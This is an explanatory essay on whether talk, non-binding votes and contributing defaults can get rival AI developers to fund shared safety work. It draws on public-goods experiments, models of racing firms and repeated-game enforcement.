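# Voluntary cooperation on safety spending among competing AI developers: what talk, votes and defaults can achieve

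## Safety spending as a public good among rival developers

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable AI systems, and each decides how much to spend on making its systems safe. The money pays for staff, computing time and tests meant to keep a system from causing accidents or helping somebody do harm. Some of it pays for things that every developer can use once they exist, such as a published training method or a common test for dangerous abilities. Economists call these things public goods because they benefit every member of a group, whether or not that member paid for them. A member who benefits from a public good but contributes less than is best for the group is free-riding. If all the members free-ride, the group ends up with less of the good than any of them would like.

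Governments can address free-riding by compelling people to contribute. Economists have also tested milder measures: letting group members talk, letting them hold a non-binding vote, or placing their money in a shared fund by default, with the option to withdraw it. Whether any of these could work among AI developers depends first on the kind of safety spending, because firms have commercial reasons to pay for much safety work.

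### What a firm gets back

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes three private reasons to make a safe product: customers pay less for goods they know to be unsafe, courts can make a company pay for injuries, and regulators can fine it. For example, chatbots that invent company policies annoy customers, and banks won't trust them with important work, so, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points out, the developer that fixes this problem gains a large advantage. Some safety research also improves the product. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model toward the answers that human raters prefer, began as a safety technique and also made chatbots more helpful, according to *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024).

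Competition can strengthen these private motives. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models one supplier of a language model and several competing firms that build products on it. Accidents raise a firm's costs, and a firm with lower costs takes sales from its rivals, so these firms generally invest more in safety than would maximise the profit of their industry. The supplier is in a different position. Its safety training improves the model for every customer at once, the access fees return only part of that gain, and it may invest too little. (Tsoy leaves catastrophic risks out of the model.)

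Competing developers also face the supplier's problem. Shared safety work is safety spending whose results also benefit rivals, such as published methods, common tests or incident reports. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists shared incident reporting and secure facilities for outside evaluators among the needs common to all its research areas. A developer that explores a new way to control an untrustworthy model pays for the failed attempts as well as the successful one, while rivals can learn from the published result without paying for the research. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* gives a second reason to expect developers to do too little of this work where the danger is a rare catastrophe, because preventing something that may never happen wins few customers in the short term.

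A developer can also spare other people harm through restraint, such as delaying a release or declining to sell a lucrative feature. Without that restraint, it may create a negative externality, a cost that one party's choice imposes on others who did not agree to it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of non-consensual AI-made intimate images, where victims bear costs that the price of developing the system does not include.

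A voluntary pact on shared safety work would make all the developers better off, because they themselves lose when everyone skimps on it. When developers skimp on restraint, however, the losers may be outsiders, and a pact helps those outsiders only if the developers care about them or suffer alongside them. Firms can also have a common interest that the public does not share. Askell and colleagues mention the price war, which every firm in it would like to end but which benefits customers.

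Delaney and colleagues sorted 80 safety papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Work on human feedback made up 39% of them. Studies that deliberately build small examples of AI deception made up 1%, and none covered the risks from AI systems that interact with one another. This loosely fits the idea that firms fund safety research that is commercially useful, but 24% of the papers concerned mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to read a model's reasoning from its internal workings, whose commercial use is less obvious. The count is also old and excludes unpublished work.

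The case that developers underinvest in safety rests mostly on theory, because better evidence is scarce. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) noted that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking, and that the threat of reputational damage might lead companies to invest more. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* reports that investment in capabilities continues to outpace safety efforts, but this gap does not prove that developers would jointly prefer to divide their spending differently.

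### The contribution game

The theory has a standard laboratory version, the contribution game, which economists call the voluntary contribution mechanism. Each player receives some money and divides it between a private account, which pays only that player, and a group account, which pays everyone:

payoff = endowment − own contribution + *a* × total contributions

Here *a* is the marginal return, the amount a contributor personally gets back from each unit put in the group account. *Conducting large, repeated, multi-game economic experiments using mobile platforms* gives two conditions that create the dilemma. First, *a* must be below 1, so that a player earns more by keeping a unit in the private account. Second, *a* times the number of players must be above 1, so that the group as a whole earns more if the player puts that unit in the group account.

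Suppose that five developers have 10 units each, and that *a*, the return to each developer from one unit contributed to the group account, is 0.4. The group account represents shared safety work. The private account represents everything else the money could buy, including chips and safety work whose results the firm keeps to itself. A firm that contributes one unit gets 0.4 back, a net loss of 0.6. Its four rivals gain 0.4 each, or 1.6 together, so the industry as a whole receives two units for the one contributed.

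If all five firms give everything, the group account holds 50 and each firm ends with 0.4 × 50 = 20. If none gives, each keeps its original 10. If four give and one does not, the free-rider ends with 10 + 0.4 × 40 = 26 and the other four end with 16 each. The table shows the choice facing one firm.

| Other firms that give all 10 units | Payoff if this firm keeps its 10 | Payoff if this firm gives its 10 |
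|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4 |
| 1 | 14 | 8 |
| 2 | 18 | 12 |
| 3 | 22 | 16 |
| 4 | 26 | 20 |

In every row, a firm's payoff is 6 higher if it keeps the money. Yet a firm would much rather be in the bottom right corner, where everyone gives, than in the top left, where nobody does. Later sections use the payoffs 20, 10, 26 and 16 again.

Some versions of the game add a provision point, a minimum total below which nobody gets the public good, often with contributions refunded if the total falls short. A provision point can make contributing the self-interested choice. Suppose a testing laboratory costs 30 units, is useless unless finished, and is worth 12 to each of the five firms. If two firms have already put in 20, a third firm with 10 units ends with 12 if it contributes them and 10 if it refuses.

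### Talk, votes and defaults

Cheap talk consists of messages that cost nothing to send, are not binding and cannot be verified. For example, the safety director of one developer might tell her four counterparts that her firm plans to put 8 of its 10 units into common tests next year. She may also know things that her firm's rivals do not, such as its costs, progress or estimate of the risk. Nothing obliges her to report this private information truthfully.

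In a non-binding vote, the group announces the result, but nobody has to follow it. For example, the five developers might vote four to one that each should spend 5% of its computing budget on tests for dangerous capabilities. Each developer could still choose how much to spend.

The default allocation is how a player's money is divided if the player does nothing. For example, a developer's draft budget could start each year with 10 units already assigned to shared safety work, so an executive who wants that money for chips has to remove the entry. The entry could also start at zero, so someone has to request the money. Talk, votes and defaults don't include sanctions, which are penalties for members who break an agreement.

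Standard theory predicts that players will contribute nothing if they care only about their own earnings and know this about one another. Each player earns more by keeping the money, whatever the others do. Playing the game ten times instead of once does not change the prediction if everyone knows which round is the last. Nobody gains by giving in the last round, so nobody has a reason to give in the round before it, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round.

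Bochet and Putterman (2004) argue in *Not Just Babble* that talk cannot get players who care only about money to cooperate, because the game offers no credible way to punish somebody who breaks a promise. They allow that talk may work if something outside the game, such as an enforceable contract, changes the payoffs, or if some players care about more than money or at least believe that others do. The same reasoning applies to a non-binding vote and a default, since neither changes the payoffs.

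People in laboratory experiments contribute more than theory predicts. Ledyard (1993), in *Public Goods*, describes an experiment in which four students receive $5 each and put what they like into envelopes, and the experimenter doubles the total and shares it out equally. Each dollar contributed returns only 50 cents to the contributor, a marginal return of 0.5, so theory predicts empty envelopes. Contributions generally total $8 to $12 out of a possible $20. When the same people play repeatedly without talking, they give less as the rounds go by. Bochet and Putterman report the same pattern from the later literature, with average contributions starting above half of the endowment and then declining steadily.

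Researchers disagree about why people start by contributing about half their money. One explanation is that many players are conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to and cut back once they see others give less. Burton-Chellew and West (2021), in *Payoff-based learning best explains the rate of decline in cooperation*, examined 237 games and favoured the explanation that many players begin confused about how the game pays and learn from their earnings. *Self-interested learning is more important than fair-minded conditional cooperation in public-goods games* provides evidence of this confusion. Of 616 participants, 504 put money into the group account even when the other players were computers and the contribution helped no one. Participants gave 41% of their money on average, including those who gave nothing, which is close to what people give when playing with one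 another.

A corporate finance department is unlikely to stay confused for long, so the opening contribution of about half is a poor guide to what companies would give unprompted. Comparisons between groups that talk and groups that do not are more reliable, because both start with a similar mix of confused and unconfused people.

### How well the description fits AI safety

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, considers whether AI safety qualifies as a public good. A public good is non-rival, meaning that one party's use leaves as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can shut others out. Safety knowledge, open testing tools and incident response procedures largely meet both criteria. A company can keep a discovery secret for a time, but the field tends to publish openly and ideas spread.

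The resources that produce the knowledge fail both tests for a public good. A chip running one company's experiments cannot run another's at the same time, and the same goes for a good researcher. Some methods that make a system safer also make it more powerful, so a developer that shares them may strengthen its competitors. The formula above leaves out that loss, as well as rivalry over market share. It also assumes that everyone can count contributions, which is doubtful for safety budgets.

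The dilemma is sometimes milder than the game implies. Blomquist and colleagues use the term "privileged group" for actors with enough resources and enough at stake to supply a public good whatever others do. They have great powers in mind, but a dominant developer could be in the same position. In the game, its own *a* would exceed 1, and it would contribute without persuasion. Askell and colleagues add that companies are made up of people who care how their products affect the world, and that a late entrant can sometimes profit from a pioneer's research. When being first brings little advantage, developers have less reason to cut corners.

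The public-good description fits least well when the good is restraint in the race itself. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) study two profit-seeking firms that choose how fast to develop their systems while safety research advances at a fixed speed. When the leading firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. If the risk is low, they race. If it is high, mutual racing is no longer stable, and pacing (the leader pauses when it gets too far ahead of safety research) serves each firm's own interest. At intermediate risk, racing and pacing are both stable, meaning that neither firm gains by departing from whichever one they are in.

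In that middle range, where racing and pacing are both stable, two entirely selfish firms might use cheap talk to settle on the better outcome. Talk can't do this in the contribution game, where selfish players have only one stable outcome. Seeing each other's progress would also help the firms. Fudenberg and Koh find that pacing is harder to sustain when firms can hide new capabilities for a while, because a firm that cheats builds a longer lead before its rival can respond.

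*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) divides the pressure to race into three parts: discounting (preferring earlier profits to later ones), the danger that each firm's speed creates for others, and the contest for the prize. Only the shared danger has a counterpart in the contribution game, so a device that works well in the laboratory could leave much of the pressure on a real developer unchanged.

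The contribution game is a good model of common tests, published methods and incident reports, but a rougher model of slowing down. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) proposes that the leading developers work together on safety research to avoid a race to the bottom. People who agree that developers should cooperate still disagree about how much compulsion this would take. Some think discussion, a non-binding vote and a default of contributing are enough to bring developers close to the spending they would jointly choose. Others think such agreements fail without enforcement, because each firm still does better by free-riding. A third group thinks firms should be free to join or stay out, but that those that join should face sanctions if they break the agreement.

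## The case that discussion, a vote and a contributing default are enough

The case for relying on discussion, a vote and a contributing default is partly practical. An agreement with penalties needs somebody to detect cheating and somebody to punish it, and it may take years to negotiate, whereas the heads of five companies could meet next month.

*New hope for the voluntary contributions mechanism* (Messer, Zarghamee, Kaiser and Schulze, 2007) reports the main evidence that these three devices work. Business students played ten rounds of the contribution game. In the last round, students with none of the devices gave 18% of their money, while those who talked first, voted, and had contributing as the default gave 94%.

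### The size of the temptation

The students played in groups of seven, and each had $1 to divide in every round. Each dollar in the group account paid every member 1.5/7 of a dollar, or about 21 cents.

If all seven give everything, each ends the round with $1.50. If nobody gives, each ends with $1. A lone free-rider does best, with $2.29, because he keeps his dollar and collects 21 cents from each of the six dollars the others gave. The other six end with $1.29 each.

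| Other players who give their whole dollar | Payoff for keeping the dollar | Payoff for giving it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.00 | $0.21 |
| 3 | $1.64 | $0.86 |
| 4 | $1.86 | $1.07 |
| 6 | $2.29 | $1.50 |

The incentive to keep one's money is stronger in this game than in the earlier example of five AI developers, in which a contributor got back 0.4 of each unit. Here a player always gains 79 cents by keeping the dollar, which is more than the 50 cents each player gains when the whole group moves from giving nothing to giving everything. Giving is also risky, because at least four of the other six players must give before a contributor ends up with more than the $1 he would have had if nobody gave.

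The average player earned about $1.09 in the last round at 18% and $1.47 at 94%, so the groups with all three devices gained 47 of the 50 cents that full cooperation would have added. Messer and Zarghamee compare this with incentive-compatible mechanisms, which are payment rules designed to give selfish people a reason to contribute, and their groups did about as well without such a rule.

### What the players discussed and voted on

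A later version of the experiment used equivalent payoffs but presented free-riding as harm to the other players. The seven players first had up to five minutes to discuss the coming vote and their contributions. The experimenters banned deals and threats, but the players seem to have read the ban loosely and talked about what they should all do. Each player then voted in secret, the experimenters announced the result, and the rounds began, with players making their choices at their own computers.

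Players voted between a private lottery and a group activity, which was the contribution game, and the majority's choice applied to the whole group. In the lottery, each player received a ticket every round and could either sell it for $1 or keep it for a coin toss that paid $2 or nothing. The vote decided only whether the group would have a shared account, and players who voted for it did not have to contribute anything. If AI developers copied this ballot, they would vote on whether to create a joint testing fund, but not on how much each firm would contribute.

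Such a vote is weak evidence of who will contribute, because a free-rider has as much reason as anyone else to vote for the group activity. In that activity, a player who keeps every dollar is sure of at least $1 a round, plus a share of whatever the others give. If the vote helps, it probably does so by drawing attention to the shared purpose just before people choose, when they have heard the arguments for the fund and most of them have endorsed it.

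The default changed only whether each dollar began in the private account or the group account. The payoffs were the same either way.

The last round matters because some players contribute early on only to encourage the others, and that motive disappears when no rounds remain. A figure of 94% in that round suggests that the students wanted to cooperate, or at least felt they ought to. The evidence is a little weaker if they didn't know the round was the last. In the later version, the instructions said that the experimenters had fixed the number of rounds in advance but did not give the number. This uncertainty would make the game more like competition among AI developers, who can't tell which year will be the last.

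### Weaker combinations

*Context and Voluntary Contributions* (Messer, Kaiser and Schulze, 2005), an earlier version of the article, gave the same figures of 18% and 94%. According to *Voting, Punishment, and Public Goods*, by Kroll, Cherry and Shogren, the 2005 paper also found that voting by itself had little effect. Kroll, Cherry and Shogren reached a similar conclusion in their own experiment with a non-binding vote.

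The evidence for the default is stronger. In *Status Quo Bias and Voluntary Contributions*, Messer, Kaiser and Schulze (2004) had groups of 20 Cornell students play producers of a fictitious commodity. The experimenters took a levy of 25 cents for each unit sold and spent it on advertising, which raised demand for every producer in the next round. They refunded the levy to any student who asked for it in a one-sentence message. In a second version, students kept the 25 cents unless they sent a message to contribute it. The students could talk for up to five minutes beforehand, but they did not vote before these rounds.

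When the levy came out automatically, students left 86% of the possible money in the fund in the first round and 51% in the eleventh. When they had to volunteer the money, they gave 50% and 15% in the same rounds. The default therefore still added about 36 percentage points in the eleventh round, as it had in the first, though Messer and colleagues expect its benefit to fade as contributions in both versions head toward zero.

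| Game | Talk | Vote | Default | Contributions in the last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 players, 10 rounds | No | No | Keep | 18% |
| 7 players, 10 rounds | Yes | Yes | Give | 94% |
| 20 producers, 11 rounds | Yes | No | Keep | 15% |
| 20 producers, 11 rounds | Yes | No | Give | 51% |

One result in the table counts against relying on discussion alone. The producers who talked but had a default of keeping the money gave 15%, no more than the students in the smaller groups who never talked. The two games differ in too many ways to compare them exactly or to credit the vote with the whole difference between 51% and 94%. Still, someone who holds this position should want discussion, a vote and a contributing default together. A pact among AI developers that began with one friendly meeting and left every safety budget at zero by default would resemble the combination that produced 15%.

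The size of the default's effect is also uncertain, because the estimate comes from four sessions with the automatic levy and two without it. The statistical tests treat the 120 students as independent observations, although students in the same session watched the same total rise and fall and presumably reacted to it.

Messer and colleagues could check their levy experiment against a real industry, which is not possible with most laboratory games. They modelled it on the American Egg Board, which used a refundable levy to fund advertising, and the decline in the students' contributions closely matched the decline among egg producers. This makes it more plausible that a default could affect businesses as well as students, though contributions in both settings had fallen by about half by the end.

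A later stage of the same experiment stopped the decline by adding a provision point, under which the advertising went ahead only if at least 70% of the students did not take back their levy, and otherwise everybody got a full refund. Contributions began at 84% and were still 80% in the eleventh round. Groups reached the 70% threshold in 40 of 44 rounds (91%), compared with 41% of rounds when the default was to keep the money. Producers' average gains were slightly lower under the voluntary scheme with refunds than under a compulsory levy, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students had already experienced the ordinary voluntary levy and a compulsory one, which may have taught them what the advertising was worth.

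This result considerably strengthens the case for voluntary cooperation, because developers could fund a shared testing laboratory under the same rule. The rule suits a single large project better than a steady flow of published research, which is useful in any quantity. The rule also allows some free-riding, since 30% of the students could withdraw without stopping the programme.

### The wider record on talk

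Researchers have studied talk far more than votes or defaults. Sally's 1995 review of 37 studies and Balliet's 2010 meta-analysis, which combined results from many experiments, are two standard summaries. Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, cite both among the evidence that letting people talk before they choose is remarkably effective. Balliet also found that talking in person worked better than exchanging written messages.

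Ostrom, Walker and Gardner compared talk with penalties in their 1992 paper *Covenants with and without a sword*. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's argument that agreements are only words unless somebody can enforce them. As Kroll and colleagues summarise the paper, penalties alone did not increase cooperation, but penalties combined with face-to-face talk did. Kroll and colleagues also describe a 2006 experiment in which Bochet, Page and Putterman found that talking, in person or in a chat room, raised cooperation more than the power to punish did without talk.

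These experiments count against the idea that cooperation depends mainly on punishment. A group that had to choose between talk and penalties might do better with talk. But talk could outperform penalties and still not bring groups close enough to full cooperation, and the combination in the 1992 paper included penalties.

The results aren't uniform either. Kroll and colleagues cite several experiments in which cheap talk had little or no effect. Field experiments, which are run in communities rather than universities, have usually found that talk helps, but Hoenow and Pourviseh cite two in which it did not. One possible reason is that people who already trust one another have less to gain from discussion.

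Hoenow and Pourviseh examined this possibility with 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Some groups played a contribution game without talking, others discussed an unrelated topic before learning about the game, and a third set discussed the game itself. The unrelated conversation raised contributions, and discussing the game raised them further. Both kinds of talk helped mainly when group members were not already close, so conversation seems to have partly substituted for friendship.

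Rival AI developers may resemble the more distant villagers, in which case they have a lot to gain from meeting. But the comparison is weak, because villagers who barely know one another are not usually competing for the same customers.

### Why talk could work when theory says it shouldn't

For voluntary cooperation to work, enough people must be willing to pass up some money under the right conditions, and talk, voting or a default must be able to create those conditions.

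Discussion could sway conditional cooperators, who contribute if they expect others to, because it can change their expectations even though the payoffs stay the same. Kroll and colleagues cite a 2001 experiment by Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr in which about half the players behaved this way. That share may be too high if some players were confused about the payoffs, as Burton-Chellew and West's work suggests.

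Suppose a group of seven has four conditional cooperators and three people who keep their money. If the four give everything, each ends the round with 86 cents, less than the $1 they would have had if nobody gave. They are likely to feel cheated and cut back, which fits the usual decline in giving when players can't talk. Now suppose a discussion convinces all seven to give. Each gets $1.50, and the conditional cooperators see nothing that would make them stop giving.

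Conditional cooperation by half the players can't explain the 94% contribution rate, though. One complete free-rider in a group of seven would withhold 14% of the money, and the students withheld only 6% on average. If half the population is selfish when left alone, then either the discussion, vote and default changed the behaviour of nearly all of the selfish half, or the share of conditional cooperators among these students was unusually high.

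In Namibia, talk raised what the villagers gave but hardly changed what they expected the others in their group to give. This counts against the explanation that talk works by changing beliefs, with a conditional cooperator expecting more from six people who say they will give, and so giving more herself. Villagers who discussed the game also understood it better, but this did not explain their higher contributions.

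Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people give because they feel bound to keep a commitment. That feeling may come from a personal standard or from an injunctive norm, a shared sense of what people ought to do. Talk would then be more robust than the belief explanation allows, since people who think it wrong to break a promise can keep theirs without being sure that everyone else will. Hoenow and Pourviseh also conclude from their review of earlier experiments that agreement and commitments to cooperate are the most influential part of a discussion, which supports this explanation.

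Promises seem to raise contributions only when people can also discuss them. In several experiments where players could announce how much they intended to give but say nothing else, the announcements did not raise contributions. A joint statement listing each developer's planned safety budget might therefore achieve less than the meeting that produced it.

Voting could strengthen the sense of commitment. Kroll and colleagues cite experiments in which voting on a policy changed contributions even though selfish players still had no reason to give. They also cite a 2004 finding by Tyran that people tend to vote for a costly proposal if they expect others to approve it. A vote could therefore turn several participants' private willingness to contribute into a public norm. The vote had little effect by itself, so it probably needs a discussion before it.

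### What the results would mean for AI developers

If each of the five developers in the earlier example gave 18% of its 10 units, they would each end with 11.8. At 94%, they would each end with 19.4, very close to the 20 they would get from full cooperation. The students reached 94% with a marginal return of only about 0.21, so by this measure the developers face an easier problem. There are also few developers, and their leaders can meet in person.

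Supporters can also argue that developers would lose little from a trial. If they set up a shared fund and contributions fell after two years, they would still have the research already funded, and they could add penalties then. The main danger is that governments might delay action they would otherwise have taken because a weak pact was in place.

A harder problem is that the explanations for why talk works are about individual people. A student who promises to give and then keeps the money breaks her own word to people she has just met. In a company, the safety director may make the promise and the finance chief may break it a year later, when the director might have left. The finance chief may not have attended the meeting or felt any obligation to the people there.

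The default offers a partial answer, because a budget line can remain after the person who added it leaves. If 5% of computing time goes to shared tests unless someone objects, the finance chief has to make a case for ending the contribution, and colleagues who care about safety can argue back. Students in the levy experiment needed only one sentence to get their money back, yet half of the possible contributions were still in the fund after eleven rounds.

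Those students had only a few dollars at stake, and nobody paid them to look for savings. A frontier developer employs people to look for savings, and the computing time could be worth many millions of dollars. Inertia may not protect a sum that large, even if it protects 25 cents, so the developers would rely mostly on their leaders' willingness to keep a promise when a competitor is catching up.

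## The case that non-binding agreements fail without enforcement

Sceptics of a voluntary pact expect developers to break their promises when a competitor catches up, because promises don't change the payoffs. In the five-developer example, a firm still earns 6 units more by keeping the money, even after a friendly meeting. The sceptics conclude that a pact needs sanctions, imposed by an outside authority or by the members themselves.

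### Unravelling from the last round

Suppose the five developers agree to contribute all their money every year until the pact expires after ten years. In year ten, no firm has future cooperation to protect, so each does best by keeping its 10 units, and all five break the agreement.

In year nine, a firm might still contribute if this could persuade its rivals to contribute in year ten. But its rivals will keep their money in year ten whatever happens, so the firm gains nothing by contributing and keeps its money in year nine too. The same reasoning applies to year eight, and so on back to the first year. Each firm therefore earns 100 units over the decade instead of the 200 it would have earned under the agreement.

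The argument depends on every firm being sure the others are selfish. If a firm thinks a rival might return a favour, it has a reason to contribute in the early years.

People in experiments do contribute at first, but the end date still affects their behavior. Anderson, Hicks and Turscak (2024), in *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules*, put 180 students into groups of four and gave each five tokens a round. A token was worth $1 to a student who kept it, or 50 cents to every group member if the student contributed it. Some groups knew they would play six rounds, and others knew they would play 11. For the rest, a die roll after each round gave the game a five in six chance of continuing.

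Students in all three versions began by giving about 2.5 tokens. In round six, those playing their last round gave 1.1 on average, while those with five rounds left gave 2.1. By round 11, the latter group was giving only 0.5, but students whose game depended on the die were still giving 2.7. Only three groups with the die lasted that long, though the difference was already statistically significant in round nine.

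In practice, cooperation breaks down near the end, rather than at once as the theory predicts. A ten-year pact among developers might work for several years, but it would probably weaken as its expiry date approached.

### Why a promise to contribute is not credible

*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) gives two tests for whether to believe what people say about their own plans. A message is self-signalling if the speaker wants others to believe it only when it is true. It is self-committing if, once others believe it, the speaker does best by carrying it out. Suppose two colleagues want to eat together and one names the restaurant she is going to. Her message passes both tests, because she would gain nothing by sending her colleague to the wrong place.

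Suppose a safety director announces that her firm will put all 10 units into the shared fund. Whether or not the firm means it, she wants her rivals to believe her and contribute, because each unit a rival contributes is worth 0.4 to her firm. Her rivals therefore learn nothing from the announcement. The promise also isn't self-committing, because if her rivals all believe it and contribute, her firm gets 26 by breaking it and 20 by keeping it. Even a rival that believes the promise earns more by not matching it.

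Bochet and Putterman let students type in possible contributions before each decision. This made no difference to average contributions, but it widened the differences between groups. Some groups cooperated more than the best groups without announcements, while others did worse than the worst of those groups because members sent false signals. The students evidently took the numbers seriously, which helped honest groups and made dishonesty more profitable in the others.

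The case against talk may be weaker for restraint in a race than for safety spending, because Fudenberg and Koh's model of two racing firms resembles a stag hunt when risk is intermediate. In the stag hunt Farrell and Rabin describe, two hunters get 9 each if both hunt the stag. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing, while one who hunts rabbits gets 8 if the other hunts the stag and 7 if not. A promise to hunt the stag is self-committing, because if the partner believes it, the hunter does best by keeping it. It isn't self-signalling, because a hunter who secretly plans to catch rabbits also gains if the other goes after the stag. The game theorist Robert Aumann argued that such a promise is not credible. Farrell and Rabin see the force of his argument but suspect that talk would still help a good deal.

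Farrell and Rabin also concede that when the stakes in the contribution problem are moderate, people in experiments often behave like conditional cooperators, and a promise between two such people is self-committing. Sceptics can reply that the sums at stake between AI developers are much larger.

### Groups that voted for the best plan and ignored it

Kroll and colleagues tested whether voting on a plan would make a group follow it. Their 140 students played in groups of five, with 10 tokens each and a marginal return of 0.4, so the payoffs of 20, 10, 26 and 16 apply exactly. Every group first played ten ordinary rounds, in which contributions fell from 46% to 27% of the tokens. The experimenters then unexpectedly announced ten more rounds, which most groups played under new rules.

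In the groups that voted, any member could propose at the start of each round how much everyone should contribute. Proposals appeared anonymously on a screen and needed three of the five votes to win. Under the binding rule, the computer then took the winning amount from everyone. Under the non-binding rule, members saw the result and contributed whatever they liked. Other groups held non-binding votes but could afterwards penalise members who had not followed the majority's decision.

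| Rule in the second ten rounds | Groups | First of these rounds | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vote | 6 | 45% | 13% |
| Non-binding vote | 8 | 58% | 23% |
| Non-binding vote with sanctions | 8 | 78% | 79% |
| Binding vote | 6 | 90% | 100% |

Under the non-binding rule, contributions had already dropped to 35% by the third vote. The students did understand the game. At the first opportunity, six of the eight groups approved the best possible plan, in which everyone gives all 10 tokens, and the other two approved it within four rounds. Of 80 votes, 54 produced a majority, and 44 of those majorities chose the best plan.

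In rounds when a proposal won, groups voted to give an average of 45.8 of their 50 tokens but gave only 21.2. Across all ten rounds, they gave an average of 18.6. On average, more than three of the five members broke the plan, so some who voted for it must have broken it too.

The non-binding vote raised contributions by only about one token per member per round compared with groups that didn't vote, and by the end the voting groups gave no more than they had before voting began. These students could propose and vote but not talk, unlike the business students who reached 94%. The experiment is therefore strong evidence against relying on a vote alone, but weaker evidence against non-binding agreements in general.

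A modest agreement may work better than an ambitious one when nobody can enforce it. *Non-binding agreements in public goods experiments* (Dannenberg, 2016) compared agreements to contribute everything with agreements on a lower minimum. Groups agreed to full cooperation at the start, but cooperation collapsed after some players broke the agreement. Players were more likely to make and keep the modest agreements when there was no punishment, while the ambitious agreements worked better when there was.

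The five developers could face the same choice. They would each end with 14 units if they each promised 4 and kept the promise, but with 12.3 if they each promised all 10 and their contributions fell to 23% of that.

Non-binding agreements have also had little effect outside universities. In a World Bank working paper, Dannenberg and Martinsson report that agreements had only a weak effect on cooperation in contribution games among members of forest user groups in Ethiopia and Nepal. The members had long depended on one another, so the result fits the finding from Namibia that talk helped mainly when villagers were not already close.

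### Sanctions by fellow members

In Kroll and colleagues' experiment, each punishment point took away 10% of the target's earnings for that round. One point cost the punisher 1 token, five points cost 9 tokens, and ten cost 30.

If four members give everything and the fifth keeps his 10 tokens, he would normally end with 26. If three of the others each assign him one point, he loses 30% of his earnings and ends with 18.2, less than the 20 he would have earned by following the plan.

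With these sanctions available, groups gave an average of 41.2 of their 50 tokens, compared with 18.6 without them. The average number of members who broke the majority's plan fell from 3.3 to 0.5. Those who did break it received about 4.3 points each, which cost them roughly 43% of their earnings in that round.

Standard theory does not predict this success. Punishing costs the punisher tokens, while everyone benefits from the better behaviour that follows, so punishment is itself a public good. If all the members are selfish, each leaves the punishing to somebody else, and the threat of punishment is no more credible than the promise to contribute. Yet members paid to punish even in the last round, when they could no longer gain from a reputation for toughness. Fehr and Gächter (1999), in *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, also found that people punished free-riders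 heavily at their own expense, and more heavily the further a free-rider fell below the group's standard.

The argument for sanctions by fellow members, like the argument for talk, must therefore assume that some members are not strictly selfish, but sanctions require less generosity. In the example above, each punisher gives up 1 token, whereas a member who contributes all 10 tokens gives up a net 6. Punishers also give up tokens only when somebody cheats, while contributors do so every round.

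Sanctions can still do more harm than good, because they destroy money, but they left groups better off in Kroll and colleagues' experiment. A group earned 100 tokens a round if everyone contributed everything and 50 if nobody contributed. Groups with sanctions stayed above 80 after paying for them, while groups with only a non-binding vote fell to about 65.

*Integrative Experiments Identify How Punishment Impacts Welfare in Public Goods Games* (2025) covers 360 versions of a public goods game with 7,100 participants. Punishment reliably raised contributions, but its effect on earnings ranged from a 43% increase to a 44% reduction. Whether players could communicate was the best predictor of punishment's effect, although most features of the game mattered in combination.

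Who can punish whom probably matters as well. In Kroll and colleagues' game, members could penalise only those who had ignored a majority decision, which ruled out revenge. They cite a 2004 experiment by Nikiforakis in which letting people punish their punishers strongly reduced both contributions and earnings. AI developers could retaliate too. For example, a firm that its rivals had shut out of a joint testing programme might stop sharing its incident reports.

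Public criticism costs less than a fine, but its effect may not last as long. According to Kroll and colleagues, Masclet and co-authors found in 2003 that players cooperated more when they could only express disapproval, but that this improvement faded faster than it did with fines. Players apparently learned that disapproval had no further consequences.

But Bochet, Page and Putterman found that open conversation worked so well that adding the power to punish brought no further improvement. Sanctions may matter more when communication is limited. Bochet and Putterman found that letting students choose a ready-made statement promising a particular contribution significantly raised contributions and earnings only if the students could also punish one another.

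### When repeated dealings can enforce a promise

The main theoretical reply to the sceptics is that firms can enforce a promise without fines if they expect to keep dealing with one another. Suppose the pact has no end date and each of the five developers follows what game theorists call a grim trigger strategy, contributing everything until anyone cheats and nothing ever again after that.

A firm that follows the rule gets 20 every year. A firm that cheats gets 26 this year and 10 every year after that. Cheating therefore gains 6 once and loses 10 a year from then on. Whether this is worthwhile depends on *w*, the weight the firm puts on next year's payoff compared with this year's. If *w* is 0.9, a unit next year is worth 0.9 units now. The firm does best by contributing if

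20 / (1 − *w*) ≥ 26 + 10*w* / (1 − *w*)

which simplifies to

*w* ≥ (26 − 20) / (26 − 10) = 0.375

A patient firm easily meets this condition. Unlike the threat of a fine, the threat to stop contributing is credible even among selfish firms, because a firm that expects its rivals to keep their money does best by keeping its own.

Repetition also makes talk more useful. Farrell and Rabin imagine two competitors, one of which proposes that both cut output to raise prices. If each will punish cheating by returning to normal competition, the proposal is self-committing, although a firm that planned to cheat would still want its rival to accept. They note that antitrust law discourages such conversations, and that experimental evidence generally supports the suspicion behind it that such conversations work.

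The rule cannot work if the firms know which round is the last, because the unravelling argument then applies again. An uncertain ending also reduces *w*, which has to cover the chance that the pact will end as well as ordinary impatience. Suppose a developer values a unit next year at 0.9 units today but sees only a 40% chance that the pact will still be running. Its *w* is 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, just too low. A developer might think this way if it expected to pull far ahead of its rivals or run out of money. (Rivalry for customers can also change the 0.375 threshold itself.)

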